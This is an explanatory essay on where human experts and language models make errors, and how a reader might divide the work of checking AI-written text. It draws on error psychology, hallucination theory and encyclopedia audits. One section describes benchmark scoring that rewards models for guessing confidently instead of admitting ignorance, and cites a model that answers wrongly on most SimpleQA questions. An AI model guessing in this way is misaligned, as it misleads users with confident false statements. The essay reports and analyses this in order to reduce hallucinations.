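# Where experts and AI models make errors, and how to divide the effort of checking AI outputs

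## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries, reports and advice on almost any subject, and some of what they write is false. A hallucination is a plausible false statement produced by an LLM. Human experts also make errors, in books, newspapers and hospital notes, and readers have had much longer to form views about what kinds of errors to expect from them. A common view is that competent sources get the argument right but make mistakes in names, dates and attributions. If this is true of both experts and LLMs, it should help someone with limited time decide which parts of an AI-written text to check.

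*Getting it wrong*, a conference paper by the Australian editor Nichols (2013), contains a clear case of the belief. Nichols describes how the science writer Michael Shermer credited four lines of verse to the "Essay on Man" and called its author, Alexander Pope, a nineteenth-century poet. Pope died in 1744, and the lines come from a different poem. Yet Nichols calls Shermer "generally quite reliable in matters of fact and argument" and sees little reason to distrust the rest of his book. Nichols also discusses the historian Pam Oliver, who misdated the 1942 submarine raid on Sydney Harbour, confused the submarines and misdescribed how a ship sank there. A reviewer still praised her careful analysis of Japanese activities in interwar Australia, which fills most of her book. The same reviewer thought she was not entirely at home in military history, so "competent source" may be too coarse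 a label even for a single author.

Some readers believe nearly the opposite. The online essay *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* uses "Gell-Mann effect" to mean experts' experience of reading press articles on their own subject and finding them fundamentally wrong. The essay's author doubts that good newspapers are that bad, and suspects that experts treat small errors as proof that the journalist misunderstands the whole field. None of the studies of science news that the author looked up tested that suspicion directly. Nichols takes a wrong date as weak evidence against an argument, while an expert who dismisses the newspaper over it takes it as strong evidence, and they can't both be right about the same kind of source.

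Many people who use LLMs already check the output selectively. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, around the start of 2025. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. These figures are self-reported, and some of the people who said they verified everything also admitted relying uncritically on LLM summaries. One participant described a fairly complete rule, which was to check more when a wrong answer would matter more, when their own knowledge was no help, and when the answer seemed illogical. Targeted checking applies the same idea within a single output, by giving more time to the parts where checking has a greater expected benefit.

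The alternative, checking a few claims at random, works badly on long texts. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) model a reader who checks a fixed number of claims and accepts the text if none of those is false. By their formula, if 2 of a text's 40 claims are false, a reader who checks 5 will miss both about 76% of the time. If the reader initially thought the text was equally likely to contain no false claims or two, finding no errors in those 5 checks raises the probability that it contains none from 50% to only about 57%. Longer texts require more checks: to be 80% confident that the text has no false claims, the reader needs 5 checks for 10 claims and 40 for 80 claims. The model treats every claim as equally important and equally likely to be checked, which Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge may not be true of real documents. A reader who knew where the errors were,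 or which ones did damage, could do better than by checking at random.

The belief that most errors are in the details can support two opposite policies. A checker might start with the details because most of the errors are there, or might skip them because a wrong date does little harm, and spend the hour on the argument. Choosing between these policies requires separating several quantities that the belief combines, and being careful about what counts as a detail.

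### Details, reasoning and omissions

A peripheral detail is a name, date, number, title, place or attribution that could be wrong without changing the conclusion. Shermer's "nineteenth-century" is presumably one, since the verse makes the same point whenever Pope lived. A decisive detail is the same kind of item, but an error in it would change the conclusion or the action taken. *Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) recounts a case in which a drug pump ran at 68 millilitres an hour instead of the ordered 6.8, and the patient died the next day.

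Core reasoning consists of the inferences, interpretations and judgments on which a conclusion rests. In an example from the essay on the Gell-Mann effect, a researcher had found that some gene variants inherited from Neanderthals contribute to early rising, and headline writers told early risers to thank the Neanderthals. Every name in such a headline can be right, but the step from "contributes" to "explains" is wrong because the variants account for only a little of the variation between people.

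An omission is an error in which something the reader needed is left out. Medicine has long treated omissions as a separate category of error. *Overview of medical errors and adverse events* distinguishes errors of commission, unintentionally doing the wrong thing, from errors of omission, unintentionally not doing the right thing. In a text, an omission might be a summary that gives a drug's dose correctly but doesn't mention another drug that must never be taken with it. Checking the summary sentence by sentence will not uncover the omission, because every sentence in it may be correct.

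Whether a detail is peripheral depends on how someone uses it. A birth year that is off by one usually doesn't matter in an essay on a poet, but the birth date on a patient's record helps staff identify the patient. *Detecting contaminated birthdates using generalized additive models* cites a public health data set of more than 20,000 patient records in which 1.5% of birth dates were wrong.

An English case shows how a shared birth date can lead to one patient being mistaken for another. *Local integrated investigation pilot 1*, by the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), reconstructs what happened to a 75-year-old woman who needed an ambulance in April 2021. The call handler searched a national database by her first two names and birth date, and selected another woman who matched on both. The hospital then booked the patient in under the other woman's health service number, and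 a week later a doctor prescribed her the other woman's medicines. She declined them and came to no harm. The call handler had entered the correct birth date, but the two women shared it, which is more likely in communities where, as in hers, people commonly record 1 January when the exact day is unknown. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient due for surgery.

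Institutions that deal with errors also classify them by their consequences. Under *Corrections and Version Control*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal publishes a correction when errors, even pervasive ones, leave the direction of the results and conclusions unchanged, and may retract the paper when they invalidate it. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991) that minor inaccuracies do not make a statement libelous if its substance is true. But to tell which details are decisive, a checker has to follow the argument well enough to see what would change if each were wrong, so sorting the details already requires some checking of the reasoning.

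### Slips and mistakes

Calling an error a "slip", as the belief does, implies something about its cause. The psychologist James Reason's 1990 definitions, which appear in the University of New Mexico's course for medical staff, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is a failure to carry out a correct intention. In an example from Nichols, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg put the diplomat Talleyrand in the service of Louis XIV, decades before Talleyrand's birth, by transposing two letters of "Louis XVI". A mistake is an action carried out as intended but based on a wrong belief, plan or judgment. The historian Jonathan King wrote that more than two thousand Australians died in the battle of Lone Pine at Gallipoli. That was roughly the number of casualties, which includes the wounded, captured and missing, and fewer than a third of them died. King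 made the same error about the battle of Fromelles, which suggests that he misunderstood the word "casualties" and makes a typing error unlikely.

Later writers have blurred these terms. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, the influential American report *To Err Is Human* classed both slips and mistakes as "errors", calling them errors of execution and errors of planning. Reason's distinction is worth keeping because slips and mistakes can each occur in details or in reasoning. King's death toll is a detail, and his error was a mistake. A writer who drops a "not" from the key sentence of a sound argument has made a slip in the core reasoning. The distinction also affects what one wrong detail implies about the others, because a slip may well be isolated but a mistaken belief will probably produce the same error wherever it applies.

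The finished text rarely shows whether an error was a slip or a mistake. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that a wrong figure in an expenses sheet may come from hitting the wrong key (a slip), picking up the wrong receipt (a mistake) or intending to cheat. Even the logs of medical pumps don't settle it, because they record the number the device registered, not the keys the nurse pressed. The distinction is even shakier for a language model, because it depends on there being an intention that the output fell short of.

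### Rate, share, severity and detection

"Most errors are in the details" describes error share, which is the number of errors of one kind divided by all errors found. A checker deciding what to distrust needs the error rate, which is the number of errors of one kind divided by the number of statements or steps of that kind. A kind with a higher error share can have a lower error rate. For example, if 6 of a text's 200 details and 1 of its 10 inferences are wrong, details account for 6 of the 7 errors, but their error rate is 3%, compared with 10% for inferences.

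| | Number in the text | Wrong | Error rate | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details | 200 | 6 | 3% | 86% |
| Inferences | 10 | 1 | 10% | 14% |

An inference picked at random here is more than three times as likely to be wrong as a detail picked at random. Six in seven errors are still among the details, because the text contains far more details than inferences, and this makes the belief look well supported.

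Error rates also depend on what counts as one item. If a stricter reader splits each of the ten inferences into three steps and still finds one wrong, the rate drops to 1 in 30, about the same as for details. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, a study of prescribing errors, for example, the error rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication, from the same prescriptions, because a day with several medicines counted as wrong if any one of them was. The counts in the table are also small. In a real text, one bad inference in ten would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from below 1% to above 40%, so a serious estimate has to pool many texts.

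Severity is how much harm an error does, or how far it changes a conclusion, if nobody catches it. The size of an error is a poor guide to its severity. Thimbleby and Cairns say that a chemotherapy dose wrong by a factor of two would probably be far more serious than a count of vitamin C pills wrong by a factor of ten. Similarly, the one wrong inference may matter more than all six wrong details in the table together if those details are birth years, but it may not if one of them is a dose. The calculation that combines severity with error rates and the effort each check takes comes later.

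All of this assumes that somebody knows how many errors there are, but usually nobody does. Detection probability is the chance that a given check or log finds an error that is there. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, human annotators had identified 47 numerical claims with the wrong source, and the study's LLM checker passed 19 of them as traceable. Its detection probability for that kind of attribution error was therefore about 60%.

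Trouble starts when detection probability differs between kinds of error. Suppose 50 errors of detail and 50 errors of reasoning exist in a newspaper's output. A fifth of the detail errors reach its correction log, the published record of errors that a newspaper, journal or other body has admitted and corrected, but only 2% of the reasoning errors do. The log then holds 10 errors of detail and 1 of reasoning. A reader of the log would conclude that 91% of the paper's errors are in the details, when the true split is even. In general,

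$$\frac{\text{detail errors found}}{\text{reasoning errors found}} = \frac{\text{detail errors made}}{\text{reasoning errors made}} \times \frac{p_{\text{detail}}}{p_{\text{reasoning}}}$$

where each *p* is a detection probability. The log gives only the left-hand side. Without some independent estimate of the last ratio, ten to one in the log is compatible with almost any mix of errors. The distortion also multiplies with the one in the table. If errors from many texts like the one with 200 details reached a log at these same rates, the six-to-one ratio would become sixty to one, and reasoning errors would all but vanish from view.

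Detection rates do differ this much in practice. *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 article on medication safety in intensive care, cites a review in which direct observers found 0.95 medication errors per patient-day while voluntary reports captured as few as 0.02. The detection method also affects which kinds of error are found. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) sorted the errors of one Dutch hospital by how they came to light. Errors of diagnosis or assessment, which are mostly errors of reasoning, made up 0.8% of the items in staff incident reports, 9.7% in patient complaints and 16% in reviews of the charts of patients who had died. Part of the gap may be real, since patients who die are not a random sample, and the 16% is based on only 51 items. Still, a manager who read only the staff reports would have thought misdiagnosis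 was very rare there. De Feijter and colleagues suggest that doctors may see no point in reporting a wrong diagnosis they already know about, or may not learn of it for a long time.

Nichols's collection should be read in the same way. He set out to collect what he calls Readily Avoidable Errors, which anyone could have corrected by quickly checking a reference work. Such a search will find many wrong titles and dates but is unlikely to find a bad inference.

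Psychological and statistical theories of error predict where details or reasoning should fail, but all the counts that might test those predictions pick up some kinds of error more readily than others. Correction logs over-represent errors that a reader noticed, an editor was willing to admit and a sentence or two can put right. Medical studies over-represent errors that hurt someone or left a trace in the notes. An audit is a planned check of a sample of statements or works, whether or not anyone has complained about them. Audits of encyclopedias still over-represent errors that a reviewer can check against a reference work or personal knowledge. Automated audits of model outputs split a text into short statements and look each one up, which suits details with a written source, while expert reviews of model reasoning need tasks on which the experts can agree what sound reasoning would look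 like. In experiments on checkers, researchers often plant the errors themselves, so they know how many there are and can measure detection probability directly, but only for the kinds of error they planted.

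## Theories of why details or reasoning go wrong

Two theories from psychology suggest that competent people make errors in details more often than in arguments, and a mathematical analysis from 2025 suggests something similar for language models. But none of the three was developed to compare details with reasoning, and each covers only part of what a checker needs to know. There are also good reasons to expect the opposite, at least for the errors that matter most.

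### Slips and expertise

James Reason refined his distinction between slips and mistakes using the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Rasmussen recognized three levels of performance, and Reason matched a type of error to each. In skill-based performance, a person follows stored patterns, as when typing a familiar name, and the errors are slips. In rule-based performance, a person recognizes a familiar kind of problem and applies a stored rule, such as the usual treatment for a common set of symptoms. In knowledge-based performance, a person faces a new situation and has to work out a plan by conscious reasoning. Rule-based and knowledge-based errors are both mistakes.

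Performance moves from knowledge-based toward skill-based as expertise grows, according to *Human Performance*, a patient-safety teaching page from the Josie King Foundation. An expert should therefore make fewer mistakes on familiar problems but still make occasional slips in typing and copying. Suppose a novice makes 20 slips and 20 mistakes in a long report, and an expert makes 16 slips and 4 mistakes. Slips make up 50% of the novice's errors and 80% of the expert's, even though the expert makes fewer of them.

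This gives the common belief some support, but a slip can occur in the reasoning as well as in a detail. Perhaps the slips that survive into print are mostly in details, because a dropped "not" makes a sentence contradict its neighbors, while "1924" for "1942" reads as smoothly as the correct date. That is a guess about proofreading and doesn't follow from the classification. The prediction also applies only to familiar tasks. Pam Oliver, the historian whose reviewer trusted her on interwar Australia but less on submarines, was probably working at different levels in different parts of one book.

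Experience can also cause mistakes. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors* calls behavior "strong but wrong" when it fits past practice but not the present circumstances, and says such errors are very hard to overcome.

The evidence for the classification is mainly observational. For example, researchers have used it to sort incidents that aircrews reported, but people can report only what they notice. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's view that mistakes are "much harder to detect" than slips, can go unnoticed for long periods, and may remain a matter of debate even after someone finds them. If he is right, any tally of known errors overstates the share of slips, and experts' errors would appear to be mostly slips even if many were mistakes.

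### Memory for gist and for exact detail

According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, people store two parallel records of what they learn. The verbatim trace holds the exact words and figures, and the gist trace holds the meaning. Verbatim traces become inaccessible sooner than gist traces. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* gives the example of a farmer with 5 sheep, 11 cows and 3 dogs. A reader keeps the exact numbers for a short time, but remembers for longer that the farmer has more cows than dogs. The gist that remains can produce false memories. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*, someone who read "pine, oak, and willow" may remember only that the words were trees, and later accept "maple" as one of the words they read.

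An expert writing from memory should therefore tend to get the argument right and some of the figures wrong. The wrong figures should often be close to the true ones, because people who remember the gist remember rough size. Small errors are harmless in some figures but may do harm in a drug dose.

Experiments support the claim that people forget details faster than gist. Sacripante, Logie and colleagues (2022), in *Forgetting rates of gist and peripheral episodic details in prose recall*, played two very short stories to young adults and asked them to retell both. The researchers scored 12 gist events, such as a father finding that his bicycle's brakes don't work, and 12 peripheral details, such as his trying to stop with his shoes. In the third experiment, people retold the stories immediately and again a month later. The average gist score fell from 9.9 to 5.6 and the average detail score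 from 7.0 to 1.6, so people kept 57% of the gist they had first recalled but only 23% of the details. In the second experiment, people also retold the stories after three days, and after a month they had kept 81% of the gist and 48% of the details. An expert who uses the same facts every week probably retains a share closer to this group's, or much more.

But forgetting a detail doesn't mean getting it wrong. The participants could leave out whatever they had forgotten, and they usually did. Of the 92 false memories in the three experiments, 79 concerned gist, meaning events rather than details. People also recalled more gist than detail, but gist was false at a higher rate too. After a month in the third experiment, roughly 5% of the gist events people reported were false, compared with under 1% of the details. A writer who has to give a date can't leave it out, and might do much worse on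 details than these participants did.

Fuzzy-trace theory also implies that at least one kind of reasoning error can increase with experience. Helm, McCormick and Reyna argue in *Expert Decision making* that people rely more on gist as they gain expertise, and that this brings both better judgment and certain biases. They cite research in which cardiologists diagnosed chest pain more accurately than general physicians while using less information. They also cite a 1991 study by Christensen and colleagues, who gave medical students, residents and physicians 12 clinical scenarios worded in terms of either survival or death. The wording affected the treatment choices of the residents and physicians but had no significant effect on those of the students.

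### Facts that no pattern predicts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation begins with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that pretraining should lead to some errors even if every training text is true. The proof relates writing to an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the source of the training data and half of them errors picked at random. To use a language model as a judge, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible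 errors. The model's error rate when writing is then at least

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_judge is the fraction of the pile that the model misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, defined here as the gap between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that the training source gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a large δ would mean that rescaling the model's probabilities could improve its fit to the data. The intuition behind the bound is that if a model can't separate true statements from a much larger number of false ones, most of the probability it should have given to the true ones ends up on the false ones.

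Suppose a question asks for the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in the training data. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it judges every date invalid. That is wrong only for the true half of the pile, so err_judge is 1/2. Two responses are valid, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5%. If the model always names a date, its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

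How often a model meets such questions depends on how many facts are missing from its training data, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item will be new is about equal to the fraction of items seen exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are of people mentioned only once, about 20% of further mentions will be of people whose birthdays aren't in the data. From this they derive the singleton bound, which is that after pretraining, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the fraction of those facts that appeared exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

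The full bound is weaker because it holds with 99% probability and subtracts three terms from the singleton fraction: the miscalibration, a term that depends on the number of possible wrong answers (2/364 for birthdays), and a sampling term, (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* for *N* training examples. If the model is perfectly calibrated and the singleton fraction is 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion examples but under 8% with a million.

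The assumptions behind the singleton bound matter more for the comparison with reasoning, because they prevent the bound from showing that models reason better than they remember. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about the same mix of things as the training data cover. They expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail. They also assume that each answer is random and independent of the others, so no pattern could help. In an earlier paper, Kalai and Santosh Vempala likewise assume that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out inference, which relies on some unseen statements following from seen ones.

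In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in n-gram models, simple programs that predict each word from the few words before it. As the fraction of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound would require a steeper rise in a perfectly calibrated model, but it allows a lower hallucination rate when miscalibration rises, as it did here. In some cases they halved the hallucination rate by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated.

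For large models, the theory implies that the type of fact matters less than how often it appears in the training data. The 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrasts national capitals, which models rarely get wrong, with dates that appear in a single obituary. References to books and articles fit the theory less well. Published work usually gets mentioned in several places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The paper's explanation is that a neural network is a poor substitute for a database of titles. This is plausible, but it means that models can get a type of detail wrong even when few details of that type appear only once in the training data.

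### Guessing, abstaining and searching

Developers could teach models to admit ignorance in the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose about 0.99 points on average. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

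Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. They give the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. They also write that the best policy is to say "I don't know" when the probability of being correct is greater than the threshold, but they must mean less. Both look like slips, since they state the rule correctly elsewhere. The first is in a detail and the second reverses a key sentence of the argument, but the argument is still sound once both are corrected.

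The *Nature* paper shows how much abstention can change an error rate. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, two OpenAI models behaved very differently under ordinary instructions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead of GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini made more than three times as many errors. When the instructions made clear that GPT-5-mini should always guess, its error rate rose to 76.7%. The difference in errors came mostly from willingness to guess, so an audit that reports only one error rate may be measuring willingness to guess as much as knowledge.

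A model that finds the right obituary through search doesn't need to have memorized the date, so the singleton bound matters much less. The model still has an incentive to guess when a search fails, as Kalai and colleagues point out, and search may not help with miscalculations. Search also introduces new errors, because the model can misread a source or cite one that doesn't support the claim. I expect search to reduce errors of recall more than errors of interpretation, but I am extrapolating from the theory.

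### Reasons to expect worse errors in reasoning

Some arguments depend on every step, so one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. If each step is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is about 90% for ten steps (0.99¹⁰) and 61% for fifty. Ten equally reliable dates in a biography also have about a 10% chance of including an error, but an error in one date doesn't make the others wrong. A wrong detail can still invalidate a conclusion that depends on it, as when a dose is calculated from the wrong weight.

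This calculation is too pessimistic when the reasoner can notice and correct errors. Catching half of them would raise the ten-step figure from 90% to 95%. Separate arguments for the same conclusion help even more. If two ten-step arguments fail independently, both fail only about 1% of the time. Extra steps can also make reasoning more reliable by replacing one hard step with many easy ones. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D.

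Errors may also be dependent because they share a cause. JoHo's *Skill based rule based and knowledge based performances chapter 3*, a student summary, gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators trusted a panel light that wrongly indicated that part of the system was closed. Any later decision based on that reading could be sensible and still be wrong. In medicine, settling on a diagnosis too early has a similar effect.

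A wrong premise can also distort the count of errors. Jonathan King gave wrong death tolls for two battles, apparently because he confused casualties with deaths. If he had made the same mistake about twelve battles, an auditor checking figures might have recorded twelve errors of detail and no error of reasoning, although one misunderstanding caused them all. The same auditor would find no error in the headline about Neanderthals and early risers.

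### What the later evidence can test

The theories are easier to compare once share, rate and severity are separate.

| Theory | Error share | Error rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, rule and knowledge levels | Slips make up more of an expert's errors on familiar tasks | Mistakes fall with expertise, by an unspecified amount | No prediction |
| Fuzzy-trace theory | No direct prediction | Exact details fade faster than gist, while some gist-based biases grow with expertise | No prediction |
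| Singleton bound | No prediction | A minimum for arbitrary facts after pretraining | No prediction |
| Guessing incentive | No prediction | Higher where a model is unsure and gets no credit for abstaining | No prediction |
| Compounding | No prediction | A conclusion is less reliable the more uncorrected steps it needs | A wrong step can overturn the conclusion |

Only compounding bears directly on severity. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats errors of every size alike, so an invented birthday and an invented dose each count as one error. Even if all the theories in the table were correct, they wouldn't settle whether a checker should start with the details. They do make predictions that could fail:

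- In independent audits of human work, exact details should have a higher error rate than main claims, especially when the author wrote from memory. If the pattern appears only in correction logs, the likelier explanation is that details are easier to detect and correct.
- Experts' errors on familiar problems should include a larger share of slips than novices' errors do. Many confident misjudgments by experts in their own field would count against this, and would fit "strong but wrong" errors or gist-based bias better.
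- Models working without search should do worse on rare facts than on common facts of the same type. If obscure and famous people's birthdays had similar error rates, the singleton account would be in trouble.
- Giving a model search should reduce errors on rare facts more than errors of interpretation, so that reasoning makes up a larger share of the errors that remain.
- Conclusions should fail more often as the number of necessary steps grows, unless the model catches its own errors or the extra steps make each one easier.
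- If wrong premises are common, errors should cluster within particular texts and agree with one another, whereas slips should be scattered more evenly.

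## Expert and automated audits of encyclopedias

Encyclopedias are a good place to look for the pattern that the common belief predicts, because they contain many names and dates but also explain difficult ideas. In a 2005 audit, specialists reported a broad mix of wrong details, misunderstandings and omissions. Two 2025 audits that used language models to search Wikipedia found mostly wrong details. Part of the difference probably comes from how the auditors searched.

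### Nature's comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica

*Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a December 2005 news article in the journal *Nature*, compared science entries on the websites of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Reporters sent each of 50 pairs of entries to an expert on the subject, without saying which encyclopedia each entry came from. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts identified 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per entry. Only eight errors were serious, four in each encyclopedia.

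According to Encyclopædia Britannica's rebuttal, *Fatally Flawed* (2006), the reporters asked reviewers to look for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. The article counted all three as inaccuracies and gave one total per encyclopedia, so the totals don't show how many were factual errors.

Eight of the 285 inaccuracies, about 3%, were serious errors, and *Nature*'s example of a serious error was "misinterpretations of important concepts". This fits the idea that most errors do little damage and the worst ones are in the reasoning. But *Nature* didn't define "serious" beyond that example. The other 277 inaccuracies included omissions and misleading statements, not just wrong dates, and somebody judged that these weren't serious.

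Wikipedia's entry on Dmitri Mendeleev, the chemist who helped create the periodic table, had the most errors. The historian Michael Gordin found 19 in it and 8 in Britannica's version. One minor error was that Wikipedia called Mendeleev the 14th child in his family, when he was the 13th. A more significant one, which could mislead a chemistry student, was a wrong account of how his work related to that of the chemist John Dalton.

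Sources also differ on Mendeleev's birth order. *Errors remedied* (2006), in Wikipedia's community newspaper *The Signpost*, explains that he was apparently the last of 13 surviving children, or of 17 in total. Britannica gave 17 without qualification. Gordin marked 14 as wrong in Wikipedia, but his own book on Mendeleev gave the same number, which he attributed to a typographical error. If he was right, the book contains the kind of slip that people expect from experts. Britannica later replied that scholars disagree about whether Mendeleev was the 13th or 14th surviving child.

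### The dispute over what counts as an error

Encyclopædia Britannica called for a full retraction of *Nature*'s study. It complained that the study treated trivial and fundamental errors alike, and that dozens of the supposed inaccuracies were differences of opinion or reasonable editorial choices. *Nature* replied that it had reported the serious errors separately, and that the company disputed fewer than half of the 123 inaccuracies.

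The disputed comments show that some kinds of error are much easier to settle than others. Anyone can look up a publication date. When one reviewer dated a book by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar to 1943, the company defended 1942 by citing the Library of Congress. Another reviewer objected that the entry on the physicist Paul Dirac left out his work on the magnetic monopole. The company answered that an 825-word article for general readers should cover only his most significant contributions, and consulting a reference work can't settle this disagreement. Disputes over interpretation were no easier to settle. A reviewer wrote that most physicists doubted that quarks are truly fundamental, and the company replied that this was "hardly the prevailing view".

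Whether a reviewer reports an omission also depends on how much of the text they see. The reviewer of "lipid" complained that the entry didn't mention saturated and unsaturated fats, but had received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article. *Nature* said it had deliberately compared summaries with summaries and had taken care not to count omissions to be expected in any summary. It conceded that the way it joined two Britannica passages on the aldol reaction may have confused that entry's reviewer.

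*Nature*'s staff also filtered the reviews before counting errors. They dropped some omissions they thought mattered only to specialists, and ignored bad phrasing unless it significantly hindered understanding. This was sensible for a study of ordinary readers, but it reduced the count of omissions and unclear explanations while probably leaving in nearly all the wrong dates.

*Nature*'s best defense was that the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both totals equally. That defense holds for comparing Wikipedia with Britannica, but not for comparing errors of detail with errors of reasoning, because a reviewer who overlooks wrong dates, or a reporter who discards omissions, distorts the mix of errors in both encyclopedias in the same direction.

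### Sorting a sample of the reviewers' comments

*Nature* later published the comments on which its totals were based. A critical blog post, *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality*, reproduces those on the first three subjects in alphabetical order: Acheulean stone tools, the herbicide Agent Orange and the chemical process known as the aldol reaction. These 19 comments, 12 about Wikipedia and 7 about Britannica, are a small sample, but they were selected by alphabetical order rather than for their content.

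A simple rule is to count a comment as a detail if changing a name, date, number or place would fix the problem, as an omission if the fix is to add something, and as a concept otherwise. This gives:

| Subject | Details | Concepts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheulean tools | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent Orange | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Aldol reaction | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 4 |

Details make up 42% of the comments, but three of the 19 comments could fit a different category. For example, one reviewer objected that Cro-Magnons did not use Acheulean tools, and the error could be a wrong name (a detail) or a misunderstanding of who made the tools (a concept). Reclassifying all three would give 6 details, 10 concepts and 3 omissions.

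Details aren't a majority on either count, but 19 comments are too few to establish much. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two-thirds, even before accounting for the fact that only three reviewers wrote all the comments. The split between subjects is more striking, with seven of the eight details coming from the archaeology entries, which are full of dates and regions, and none from the chemistry entries.

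The Agent Orange comments also show that a count of inaccuracies is a poor measure of severity, because each inaccuracy counts as one, however minor. The reviewer described a wrong end date in Britannica as "very minor". The same reviewer found that Wikipedia's entry blamed the herbicides themselves, when the concern was dioxin, a contaminant from their manufacture.

### Contradictions inside Wikipedia

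Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), looked for errors without asking experts to read whole articles. Their tool, CLAIRE, takes a short statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. Along the way it looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to separate people or places with similar names. It then gives the statement a score from 0 to 1 for how inconsistent it appears, and a person reviews the evidence. (Experienced Wikipedia editors also tried the tool in an experiment described later.)

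To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 statements at random from a November 2024 copy of English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human checkers confirmed 23. The estimated rate is 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

Semnani and colleagues describe the result as "at least 3.3%" because CLAIRE may miss contradictions. The scores they report for a separate test set imply that it flags about 86% of the known contradictions, but annotators had found those with CLAIRE's help, so it may well miss more than 14% of all contradictions. The true rate could also be lower than 3.3% because of sampling error, and the bottom of their margin is 1.6%.

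The share of statements that are wrong could be higher or lower than 3.3%. If one article dates an event to 1914 and another to 1915, both statements count as inconsistent, though one of them may be right. The estimate also leaves out every error that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

The rate matters for audits of language models, which often use Wikipedia as the answer key. In FEVEROUS, a data set for testing automated fact-checkers, the researchers estimated that 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. One such claim repeated a table that dated the French title Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, but the first duke was born that year and received the title in 1515.

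The random sample yielded too few confirmed contradictions to show much about their types, so the breakdown comes from a separate set. The researchers took 10,000 passages from important articles and had an LLM split them into 89,300 statements. An automatic filter kept the 1,880 most likely to be inconsistent. Annotators discarded those that misrepresented their source passage and judged 331 of the remaining 955 to be inconsistent.

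| Type of inconsistency | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numerical | 54.7% |
| Logical | 17.5% |
| Definitional | 10.6% |
| Temporal | 7.9% |
| Named entity | 6.0% |
| Categorical | 2.1% |
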